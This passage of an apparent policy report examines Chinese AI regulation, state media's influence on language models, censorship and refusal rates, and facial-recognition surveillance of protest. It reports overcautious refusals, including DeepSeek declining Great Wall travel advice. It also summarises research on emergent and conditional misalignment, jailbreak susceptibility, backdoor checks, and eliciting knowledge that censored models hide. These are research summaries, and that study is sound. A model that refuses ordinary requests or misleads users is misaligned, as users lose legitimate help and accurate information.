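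Messaging platforms add another layer of censorship when users try to share what they have read. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about Xi's reference to "immortality". The message stayed visible on the sender's desktop but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

The authorities tolerate fewer failures once a service is public than during pre-release testing. A September 2025 guide described in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* tells providers to immediately report serious incidents, including grave violations of core socialist values, that occur five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society.

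Officials can also summon a company and order corrections. Shanghai's cyberspace office did this in June 2025 to Zhumengdao, a chatbot app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content. National campaigns cover many companies at once. One in 2025 first targeted unregistered models and poor controls on training data, then rumours, pornography, impersonation and fake accounts. By June, 15 large platforms and AI services in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 items and 2,700 AI agents. Woo reports that 960,000 items were removed during three months of an enforcement campaign, which may overlap with the Shanghai count. Neither figure shows how much of the deleted material was political.

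### Political control and consumer protection

The same system also protects people from harms that have little to do with politics. The clearest example is the rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026. ABC Color's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA que imitan personalidad* (2026) reports that they ban excessive flattery, emotional manipulation, and content that encourages suicide or self-harm. Providers must show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and may not offer minors virtual relatives or companions. Features for children under 14 need a parent's consent. Customer service, work and educational tools are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction.

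The government says it aims to balance innovation with security and the public interest. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft that combined similar protections with a duty to uphold core socialist values. The draft would have required a security assessment when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Such a threshold helps officials find both products that could harm many children and products that many adults could use to organise.

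Shortly before the final rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. Users could create these agents and change their conversational style, which made the agents hard to supervise.

Labelling rules also serve both consumer protection and political control. The European Union and California have passed laws requiring labels on AI-generated content, so such rules are not unique to authoritarian states. In China, labels and metadata can warn viewers about a fake video, but they also make it easier to trace and punish people who spread real criticism. China's bans on subversion and harm to the "national image" are much harder to explain as consumer protection.

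In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Wang (2026) considers information control a core design requirement of the Chinese system. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told Woo that political content has always been the party's top priority, but that some officials care deeply about other social effects, especially on children. The rules are consistent with both descriptions. Foreign researchers have found that Chinese chatbots produce less violent and pornographic content by some measures, but Sheehan said they were easier to jailbreak than American ones in recent tests in English.

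### The cost to developers

*Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that China largely caught up with the United States in AI while enforcing the world's most burdensome AI regulations. At first, some companies waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Regulators became faster and more reasonable as they gained experience, and they wrote narrow rules that they could revise quickly. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) concludes that the system "didn’t dramatically slow down innovation".

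The sequence of events is good evidence that companies can progress rapidly under strict rules on public services, but it can't show how fast Chinese companies would have moved without them. Sheehan gives more weight to talent, capital and computing power. China also has twice the energy capacity of the United States, according to Yu's essay on managed pluralism. Chinese developers may also have learned from American models. Wang notes that in February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' outputs on an industrial scale.

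The design of the rules probably limited the damage. Registration applies to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can keep training and testing its next model while it waits for permission to launch the last one. Its domestic competitors face the same wait, and China blocks Western chatbots, as Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) points out. After an important update, the standard calls for another in-house assessment, which is probably less burdensome than a full review by officials.

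Small companies find these costs harder to bear. Alibaba can spread the expense of question banks, annotators and monitoring staff across many products, while a start-up might run out of money during a six-month wait. The registry lists only the services that passed, so we can't use its growth to learn about companies that failed or never applied. Sheehan's claim is therefore fairly strong for the capabilities of the largest laboratories, but weaker for consumer products and start-ups, particularly in 2023 and 2024.

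The burden of these controls could also grow again. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Chinese leaders have loosened control of AI when they felt technologically or economically weak, and tightened it when they felt strong. DeepSeek's success restored their confidence in the technology, but the economy remained sluggish, so they now have reasons both to tighten control and to loosen it.

### Agents and frontier risks

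Question-and-answer tests are less useful for AI agents, because an agent might write harmless sentences while deleting the wrong files. In May 2026 the government published a separate framework for agents. High-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety will have mandatory standards, registration and product recalls, while low-risk fields will regulate themselves, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The government plans to give agents digital identities so that it can trace them. It also wants 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, which gives officials a reason to keep registration quick.

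The draft export controls address the dangers of advanced models in more detail. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the abilities that would trigger an outright export ban, including a high success rate at running malicious code, escaping from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and copying itself. These limits would apply only to exported systems. A separate draft on research ethics, from August 2025, would require expert ethical review of research on highly autonomous decision systems. The standard that the Hangzhou chatbot must meet requires regular checks for backdoors, but its 31 risks do not include escape or self-replication.

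## What values a state-controlled model learns

A chatbot can pass China's official content test without having learned any official values, because the assessors see only its answers. Learned values are the stable preferences that a model shows across situations, including ones where nobody mentions politics. As AI becomes more capable, these values matter more than filters, because a system that writes software, advises officials and summarises their reports will often face situations that censors didn't anticipate when they chose keywords to block.

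### Three goals that can conflict

A one-party state might want a model that avoids forbidden topics, one that consistently gives the official account in any language and on any task, or one that obeys the leadership.

| Goal | How a developer could train it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Reward refusals on a list of sensitive questions | The model still contains the forbidden information |
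| Belief | Fill the pretraining text with official accounts, remove rival ones and reward official answers | The official line changes |
| Obedience | Reward the model for following a recognised authority, even against its earlier training | Somebody has to decide who the authority is |

China's technical standard requires companies to show that their models refuse some political questions and answer others acceptably, so it covers avoidance and, to some extent, belief. It does not require a model to obey Xi Jinping or any other person.

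When official doctrine changes, a model trained to follow the state's instructions can adapt faster than one that has learned the doctrine itself. In December 2022 the Chinese government abandoned most of its zero-COVID controls within weeks, after defending them for almost three years. A company could have changed a keyword filter the same day. A model that had learned to support the controls from millions of articles would have kept producing arguments for them until someone retrained it, while a model trained to follow instructions would have switched as soon as it received the new one.

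A leader's orders can also contradict doctrine that is still in force. The party's constitution forbids all forms of personality cult. If Xi's office asked for a campaign glorifying him, a model that had learned the constitution thoroughly might object, while an obedient one would write the slogans, so Xi might prefer the obedient model. His colleagues have more reason to want a model that follows written rules. But fixed doctrine could contribute to value lock-in, in which one set of values governs for a very long time and cannot be changed from within.

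Training a model to obey the leadership poses a problem because the leadership can change suddenly. The Chinese Communist Party's 1969 constitution named Lin Biao as Mao Zedong's successor. Two years later, Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the party denounced him as a traitor. Someone would have had to tell such a model that Lin was no longer part of the leadership, and that person would have been worth watching because they could influence whom the model obeyed.

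### Where values enter a model

A developer can influence a model's values through its pretraining text, its post-training and the instructions it receives when people use it. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) compares how difficult each method is and how deeply it changes the model.

Filtering the pretraining text takes the most money and expertise, and has the deepest effect. A model can't repeat a fact missing from that text unless later training or the user supplies it. The state can also add text. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models.

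A censor can shape a model's values in post-training, which costs less than pre-training. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. A censor could select annotators who support the party and tell them which answers to prefer. Some developers instead write a list of principles and have a model criticise and revise its own answers using that list, so a censor would only have to rewrite the list. These changes persist in the weights, but more training or a clever prompt can sometimes override them.

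System instructions are hidden text that an operator places before the user's question. They cost almost nothing and take effect immediately, but they don't change the model's weights. The clearest public attempt to steer a model towards one person's views used this method in the United States. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, and the changes apparently came through its system instructions. One instruction was to be more "politically incorrect". Grok then produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler, which suggests that a leader's short, vague order may push a model further than he intended.

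### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, because developers everywhere train on text from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this influence through six linked studies.

The study first compared the almost 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text, with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared so much wording with the official articles that readers would generally suspect copying. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about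 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of them.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had memorized state media. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked how closely their completions matched the originals. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The phrases were therefore probably in their training data.

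To test how such text affects a model, the researchers used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data had included very little Chinese. They retrained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled but unscripted news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. All three then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked the models 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer.

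After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The retraining also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

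The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A small but consistent change could produce the same score, although the answers about autocracy show that some changes were large. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more. The experiment used the scripted articles last, whereas a commercial developer would normally mix them with other text.

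The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, and translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell the original language. Nine research assistants rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answers about China as more favourable than the English ones in 75.3% of comparisons. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When AI models judged the answers, the larger models had wider gaps.

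| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The pattern also appeared in 952 questions that real people had asked about Xi or the party, most from ChatGPT logs.

In the retraining experiment, scripted news had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese text, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to people who write in Chinese having a better opinion of China. Waight and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, by comparing answers in that language with answers in English. Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government in countries with less press freedom. In countries with the freest press, they differed little from the English answers or were slightly more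 critical. The result held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison. It is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways.

State media can make up an even larger share of the text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles and finds that such material accounts for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. The collection includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the figure doesn't measure Chinese propaganda alone.

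### The check on newer models

The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers have since repeated several of the tests with newer models. *Cross-National Audit*, a page on their project website, covers nine of these models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across countries, press freedom still correlated inversely with favourable answers in the national language, with a correlation of −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

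The new check uses different AI judges from the original paper and leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which the original included. Leaving out refusals matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6% of the questions in the 37-country test, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5. Newer models completed far more of the state media phrases than older ones, but *Memorization Evidence* notes that the researchers prompted the two groups differently, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the models.

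Comparing a model's answers across languages can also make a thoroughly pro-government model look balanced, because its slant is the same in each language. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and describes DeepSeek V4 Pro as uniformly favourable to China in both Chinese and English. In the original paper, an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. Text from the Chinese web could explain a slant that appears only in Chinese, but an equally strong slant in English probably also reflects the developer's choices.

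### What Chinese developers add

Refusals provide more evidence about those choices. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

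When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The researchers also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts. DeepSeek had the highest rate, about 22%, while the lowest rate among the Chinese models was about 8%. The GPT models ranged from 6% to 10%, which gives a rough baseline for models without Chinese censorship. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the sensitive part. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner jailed for calling for political reform, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

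All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause of the gap between Chinese and American models, asking in English should have removed most of it. Pan and Xu conclude that training text plays a part but can't explain the whole gap. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a Chinese developer may have filtered its English training data too. The official standard sets the same limits for foreign sources as for domestic ones. Comparing languages can't separate the effect of that filtering from the effect of post-training.

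Pan and Xu found a much smaller difference between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker Chinese models or different customer tastes can't fully explain the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules on generative AI took effect. This suggests that the rules increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

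Waight and colleagues mostly studied how favourable a model's answers were, while Pan and Xu studied whether the model answered and whether it left out the key facts. Together, the two papers suggest that state media on the web can make even a foreign model's answers in Chinese more favourable in tone, but that most refusals come from the developer.

### Suppressed knowledge

A model that refuses a question or answers it falsely may still contain the correct information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, which often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The same models occasionally answered correctly, so the information was still in the weights.

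The researchers could bring out more of it without teaching the models any Chinese history. They left out the formatting that normally marks a text as a conversation, showed the models a few examples of suitable answers, or trained them on general examples of honesty. The most effective techniques also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and a much larger Qwen model.

Of the three goals, Qwen's training achieved avoidance and some lying, but not belief. To get closer to belief, a developer would have to remove the unwanted history before pretraining, but Chinese companies rely on foreign text to compete. If training suppresses information without removing it, foreign developers can more easily restore it by retraining open weights, and an official with direct access to the weights could learn things that the public chatbot hides.

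### Whether political training spreads

Training a model to mislead people about Tiananmen might also affect how it behaves elsewhere. The main reason to expect this is a set of experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow task causes bad behaviour on many others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the best-known case, from 2025. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the code's apparent purpose mattered more than the code itself.

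Training material doesn't have to be harmful to change a model's broader behaviour. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a related experiment in which training a model on outdated bird names changed the identity it adopted on other subjects. By analogy, a model trained to repeat party history might learn only that history, or it might also learn to favour authority or deceive users generally.

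The analogy has weaknesses. Some researchers object that training on one narrow kind of data is a poor substitute for full training, in which a developer would mix political examples with a lot of ordinary material. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the reasons for the spread remain disputed, and that the measured rate changes substantially depending on which judge or threshold is used to score the same answers.

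The closest real test comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote in response to neutral requests had serious security flaws. The share rose to about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the open weights itself, so a filter in DeepSeek's app can't explain the difference. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, but it couldn't inspect the training data and didn't establish this. If political training is responsible, it would also harm the state, since a power company or police department in Tibet has to mention Tibet in its own requests.

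The evidence that avoidance spreads seems clearer than the evidence that malice does. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the 37-country test, and none of those it refused were about China. Its developer may have deliberately made it cautious about every government, or it may have learned to avoid more than anyone intended.

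A model can keep some of its old behaviour after retraining. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers, did much better on standard tests but still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. The paper didn't test political doctrine, but if doctrine behaves similarly, a model retrained after a change in the party line could pass its new tests and still return to the old line when a user pasted in an old editorial.

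### An agent that looks up the doctrine

A system can look up the official line without having learned it. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that Xinhuanet, part of the official Xinhua news agency, planned to spend more than 1.1 billion yuan (about $162 million) on an AI agent called Xinhua Yudian, or "Xinhua lexicon". In stock exchange filings, the company described it as a tool for learning, researching and spreading Xi Jinping Thought. It would also provide news, with the stated aim of helping users cope with information overload and tell truth from falsehood.

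Xinhua's planned AI agent will draw on a curated, state-controlled database, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China’s Xinhua to Invest in AI Tool to Promote Xi Jinping’s Ideology* (2026). Such systems usually search a database for relevant passages and give them to a language model along with the user's question, and the model bases its answer on them. When doctrine changes, editors can replace the documents without retraining the model. To Vima's *China to Spend $162M on AI Agent to Spread Xi Jinping’s Ideology* adds that the agent would flag citation errors in political texts, which would help officials who must quote Xi exactly.

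In 2024, China's cyberspace academy announced a chatbot trained on seven databases, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Six were mostly about information technology, and the seventh contained Xi Jinping Thought.

A database gives the party much tighter control over wording than training does, but only for questions that the documents cover. The model still has to interpret the passages it retrieves, and if the search finds nothing useful, it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. The method also suits a reference tool better than an agent managing a budget or a power grid, because most of the agent's decisions will concern matters Xi has never addressed.

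### Safety methods as tools of censorship

The methods developers use to make models safe can also make them loyal to a government. These methods are part of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to act in line with human intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods work equally well whoever chooses the values. Training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre. Better classifiers catch more dissent as well as more dangerous requests, and resistance to jailbreaks makes it harder for citizens to get censored information from a model.

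Filtering training data can also counter state influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses other opinions on some subjects, so Russian web text overrepresents the state's position. A Chinese censor could describe the removal of Western news reports in similar terms. The important differences are that TildeOpen's developers published what they did and that their users can freely choose another model.

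Safety training may produce some censorship by accident. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) says major American models often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi but readily criticise democratic ones. The OECD entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence. By contrast, Anthropic reported that its Claude models scored 94% on its own test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026).

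Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because unsafe models already harm people and more autonomous ones could do much greater damage. They recommend independent audits, competition between developers and public tests for censorship. They also consider the view that the danger is exaggerated, because governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models, and courts in democracies can prevent abuse.

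Courts offer little protection in a one-party state, and the state has other ways to control which models people use. China censored the internet long before language models existed, and its companies can develop alignment methods without Western help. But alignment methods do help the Communist Party get a capable model of its own that keeps to the official line, which a ban on foreign models can't provide.

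A state can make a model avoid most banned topics with keyword lists and crude refusal training. Reliable obedience from a highly capable system that acts on its own is much harder to achieve, and no developer in any country has shown that it can guarantee this. A regime that wanted to give such a system important work would need many of the same advances as a company trying to make one safe.

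## Whether AI surveillance prevents protest

Chinese police were buying facial recognition years before the government wrote rules for chatbots, and they have used it long enough for researchers to test whether it reduces unrest. The results are the best evidence so far on AI and regime durability, but they bear mainly on popular uprisings, which are only one way a regime can end. Facial recognition is also far narrower than a general-purpose model, since it matches a face on camera with a stored photograph.

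### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined three sets of records on China. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, and found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter of the events in their sample were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and companies that make facial recognition. In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The third set listed the new software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered with the government.

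When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and the surrounding countryside) rose by one standard deviation, its public security agencies signed about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police were mostly reacting to unrest rather than anticipating it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, and a year later they were hiring fewer officers and putting a larger share of them in desk jobs.

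This pattern makes the technology's effect hard to measure. If restive places buy the most facial recognition, a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects unrest but which no official controls. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them onto the streets.

The researchers started with 18 weather measures, such as rainfall, wind speed and visibility, and used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Local weather was predictive mainly on days when unrest was also happening elsewhere in China, presumably because people were already inclined to protest. The researchers could then test whether the same weather favourable to protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

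It did. Their main estimate of how strongly favourable weather increases unrest is:

effect of weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

Here A is the amount of facial recognition that the local public security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average amount (A = 0), weather one standard deviation more favourable to protest than usual is associated with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. Where A is 1, the increase is 0.69, a quarter less. If the weather would otherwise have led to 20 extra incidents, the additional facial recognition would prevent about five.

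Combining facial recognition with cameras had a larger effect. The paper reports that it reduced unrest by half, though its baseline coefficients imply a reduction of about 62%. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, perhaps because the police still need a way to identify the people recorded.

### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers checked whether something other than police technology could explain the result. Prefectures that buy a lot of AI might have more capable governments, which could reduce unrest in other ways. So they ran a placebo test on facial-recognition companies' contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. These purchases had no statistically significant effect on how much unrest followed favourable weather. Recent unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion didn't explain the pattern either, and accounting for past police hiring hardly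 changed it.

The estimate is still imprecise. With all the economic and population controls included, the reduction is 28%, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2% to 54%. The placebo estimate is also uncertain enough that the true difference between police and other purchases could be small. The weather varied by chance, but officials chose how much facial recognition to buy, and those who bought more may also have adopted other methods of control that the researchers didn't measure.

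In ordinary weather, facial recognition alone made almost no difference to unrest. Prefectures that had built up more of both technologies had slightly more unrest, perhaps because unrest tends to recur and police buy equipment in response. The technology seems to have made surges smaller without much reducing everyday unrest.

Police who suppress a protest may also suppress news of it, which would make surveillance look more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that Radio Free Asia, which is outside the censors' control, recorded very similar levels of unrest. They also found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. These checks support the finding for 2014 to 2020, but they are less reassuring for later years if censorship has become stricter.

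*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a newer paper for an August 2026 conference, supports the distinction between cameras and facial recognition. It used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. The number of cameras alone was not reliably associated with a city's total. In the most heavily monitored places, there were fewer protests within about 200 metres of cameras, and some protests may have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away. These findings are correlations, but they draw on a much larger set of protests than the earlier research and use a different method.

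Surveillance of the state's own staff may explain part of the decline in protest. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on 51,611 Chinese procurement contracts. Many Chinese cities employ grid workers, who each monitor a small group of households and mediate disputes. Their supervisors used to have little idea whether they were patrolling. Grid workers now carry phones that track their location, and they must upload live photographs from their rounds. Zhang found fewer protests in cities that monitored grid workers this way. He also found that surveillance of citizens can reduce protest by itself, but an alert is of little use if nobody acts on it. A city that buys facial recognition may buy tracking software for its staff in the same year, so a study that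 measures only one could overstate its effect.

### Police contracts and the companies that won them

Facial-recognition companies also benefited from unrest. *AI-tocracy* treats a public security contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of winning its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Before the contract, its output had followed the same trend as other companies'. It also produced more software for commercial customers and became three times as likely to start exporting.

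A police contract pays a company and can also give it access to a huge collection of faces and video, which it can use to train software for shops or banks. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other companies lost out. They conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to police contracts, and the contracts pay for better technology that suppresses further unrest.

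The cycle may not extend to general-purpose AI. The researchers counted new products and major upgrades, most of which were small improvements. Police data was also unusually well suited to facial recognition because it included the labelled photographs that developers needed. Police video would be much less help to a company training a language model, which needs large amounts of text, advanced chips and many kinds of customers.

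Foreign governments also buy these products. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,636 international facial-recognition deals from 2008 to 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies accounted for 44% of China's deals, compared with 24% of America's. The difference didn't appear in China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics.

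These governments were more likely to import Chinese facial recognition in years of domestic unrest, while established democracies showed no such pattern. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (Feldstein 2019) describes an early example from 2018, when the Chinese start-up CloudWalk reportedly agreed to supply Zimbabwe's security services and help build a national image database. Zimbabwe's authorities violently cracked down after an election the same year.

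The trade data show what governments wanted, but not whether the technology prevented protest. Importing countries tended to tighten restrictions on opposition parties and the media at about the same time, so a later fall in protest could have several causes. A buyer may also lack the national photo database, dense camera network or local staff that Chinese police rely on. The evidence that facial recognition reduced unrest therefore applies only to China.

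### Fewer protests and regime survival

A country may have no protests because its citizens are content, because they are afraid, or because they cannot organise. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, use game theory to analyse the third case. In their model, a government decides how much to spend on preventing opposition groups from forming, and the groups decide how hard to try, each anticipating the other's choice. New technology helps both sides, but they predict that governments will respond by doing more to prevent protests. Massacres might then become rarer because fewer protests form, even if governments are just as willing to shoot protesters. They suggest this as one reason why China has had no recent crackdown on the scale of Tiananmen.

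If they are right, protest counts can understate the effect of surveillance, because a movement that the police break up at its first meeting never appears in the data. But the counts can also overstate its importance. Most Chinese protests involve dozens or a few hundred people with complaints about local officials, and few seek to change the regime. Preventing a hundred protests over unpaid wages may do little to prevent a nationwide revolt, and could even make one more likely if those protests would have alerted Beijing to a problem it could fix.

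The illustrative regime from the beginning of the report has a 3% yearly failure rate, of which uprisings account for 0.5 percentage points. If facial recognition reduced the risk of an uprising by a quarter, as it did for weather-related unrest in China, the failure rate would fall to 2.875% and the regime's chance of lasting 20 years would rise from 54% to 56%. If it halved the risk, the chance would be 57%. Even these small gains depend on surveillance preventing revolutions as effectively as it prevents local incidents, which nobody has shown.

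Beraja and colleagues claim that AI contributes to the Chinese state's capacity for coercion. They explicitly don't claim that it is "yet" the main source of China's political stability. The Chinese Communist Party had kept power for decades before facial recognition became useful to it, with the help of economic growth, censorship, a large police force and control over promotions.

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, find that dictatorships, like individual leaders, have become less likely to fall to coups and more likely to fall to protests, as a share of all that fall. Between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third of the dictatorships that fell, and protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. A tool that prevents protest may therefore help a modern dictator more than the longer historical record suggests.

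They then measured digital repression with an index based on experts' ratings of how far each government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, filters and shuts down the internet, and runs its own alternatives to social media. The index doesn't measure AI separately, so a government can score highly simply by cutting off the internet.

| Outcome | Change when digital repression rises by one unit | Strength of the evidence |
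|---|---|---|
| Any protest in a given year | 4 to 6 percentage points less likely, from a baseline of 58% | Holds within the same regime over time |
| Amount of protest | 6% to 10% lower | Holds within the same regime over time |
| Torture and political killings | Higher | Holds in several versions of the test |
| Regime collapse, comparing different regimes | About 1.3 percentage points less likely each year, from a baseline of almost 4% | Not statistically significant with other standard methods |
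| Regime collapse, comparing a regime with itself over time | Close to zero | Not statistically significant |

If digital repression caused the fall of 1.3 percentage points, the effect would be large. A regime with a 3.8% annual failure rate has an expected life of about 26 years, compared with 40 years at 2.5%. But strong regimes may be better at building censorship systems, so the difference between regimes could reflect their existing strength. Comparing each regime with itself over time avoids much of this problem, and the effect disappears when this is done. However, the data include only 41 collapses, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

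The increase in violence suggests that digital tools don't replace older forms of repression. Police can use these tools to decide whom to arrest. In Egypt, the authorities installed spying software on dissidents' phones and, by 2019, had arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. In Cambodia, protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 while the government expanded its control of the internet. The government had also used force against demonstrators, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from the digital controls.

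Data that end in 2017 also provide little evidence about AI in 2026. A leader who faces fewer protests can still be ousted by his colleagues. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) notes that research on digital repression has mostly neglected this threat.

### The false-positive problem

The evidence so far suggests that surveillance can reduce protest, but not that it can eliminate it. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that surveillance will never eliminate protest, because predicting who is dangerous always involves a trade-off between missing real opponents and flagging innocent people or harmless messages as threats (false positives). A system gives each person or message a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also produces more false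 positives.

Real threats are rare, which makes false positives a bigger problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. If it is 99% accurate for both groups, it will probably catch all ten. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat. The police can either ignore the list and waste the money they spent on the system, or investigate everyone on it and anger thousands of innocent people.

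They argue that better AI can't solve this. Threats will still be rare, and people will change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for, by using code words or leaving their phones at home. Officials and companies will also distort the data to please their superiors, which the next section covers along with self-censorship.

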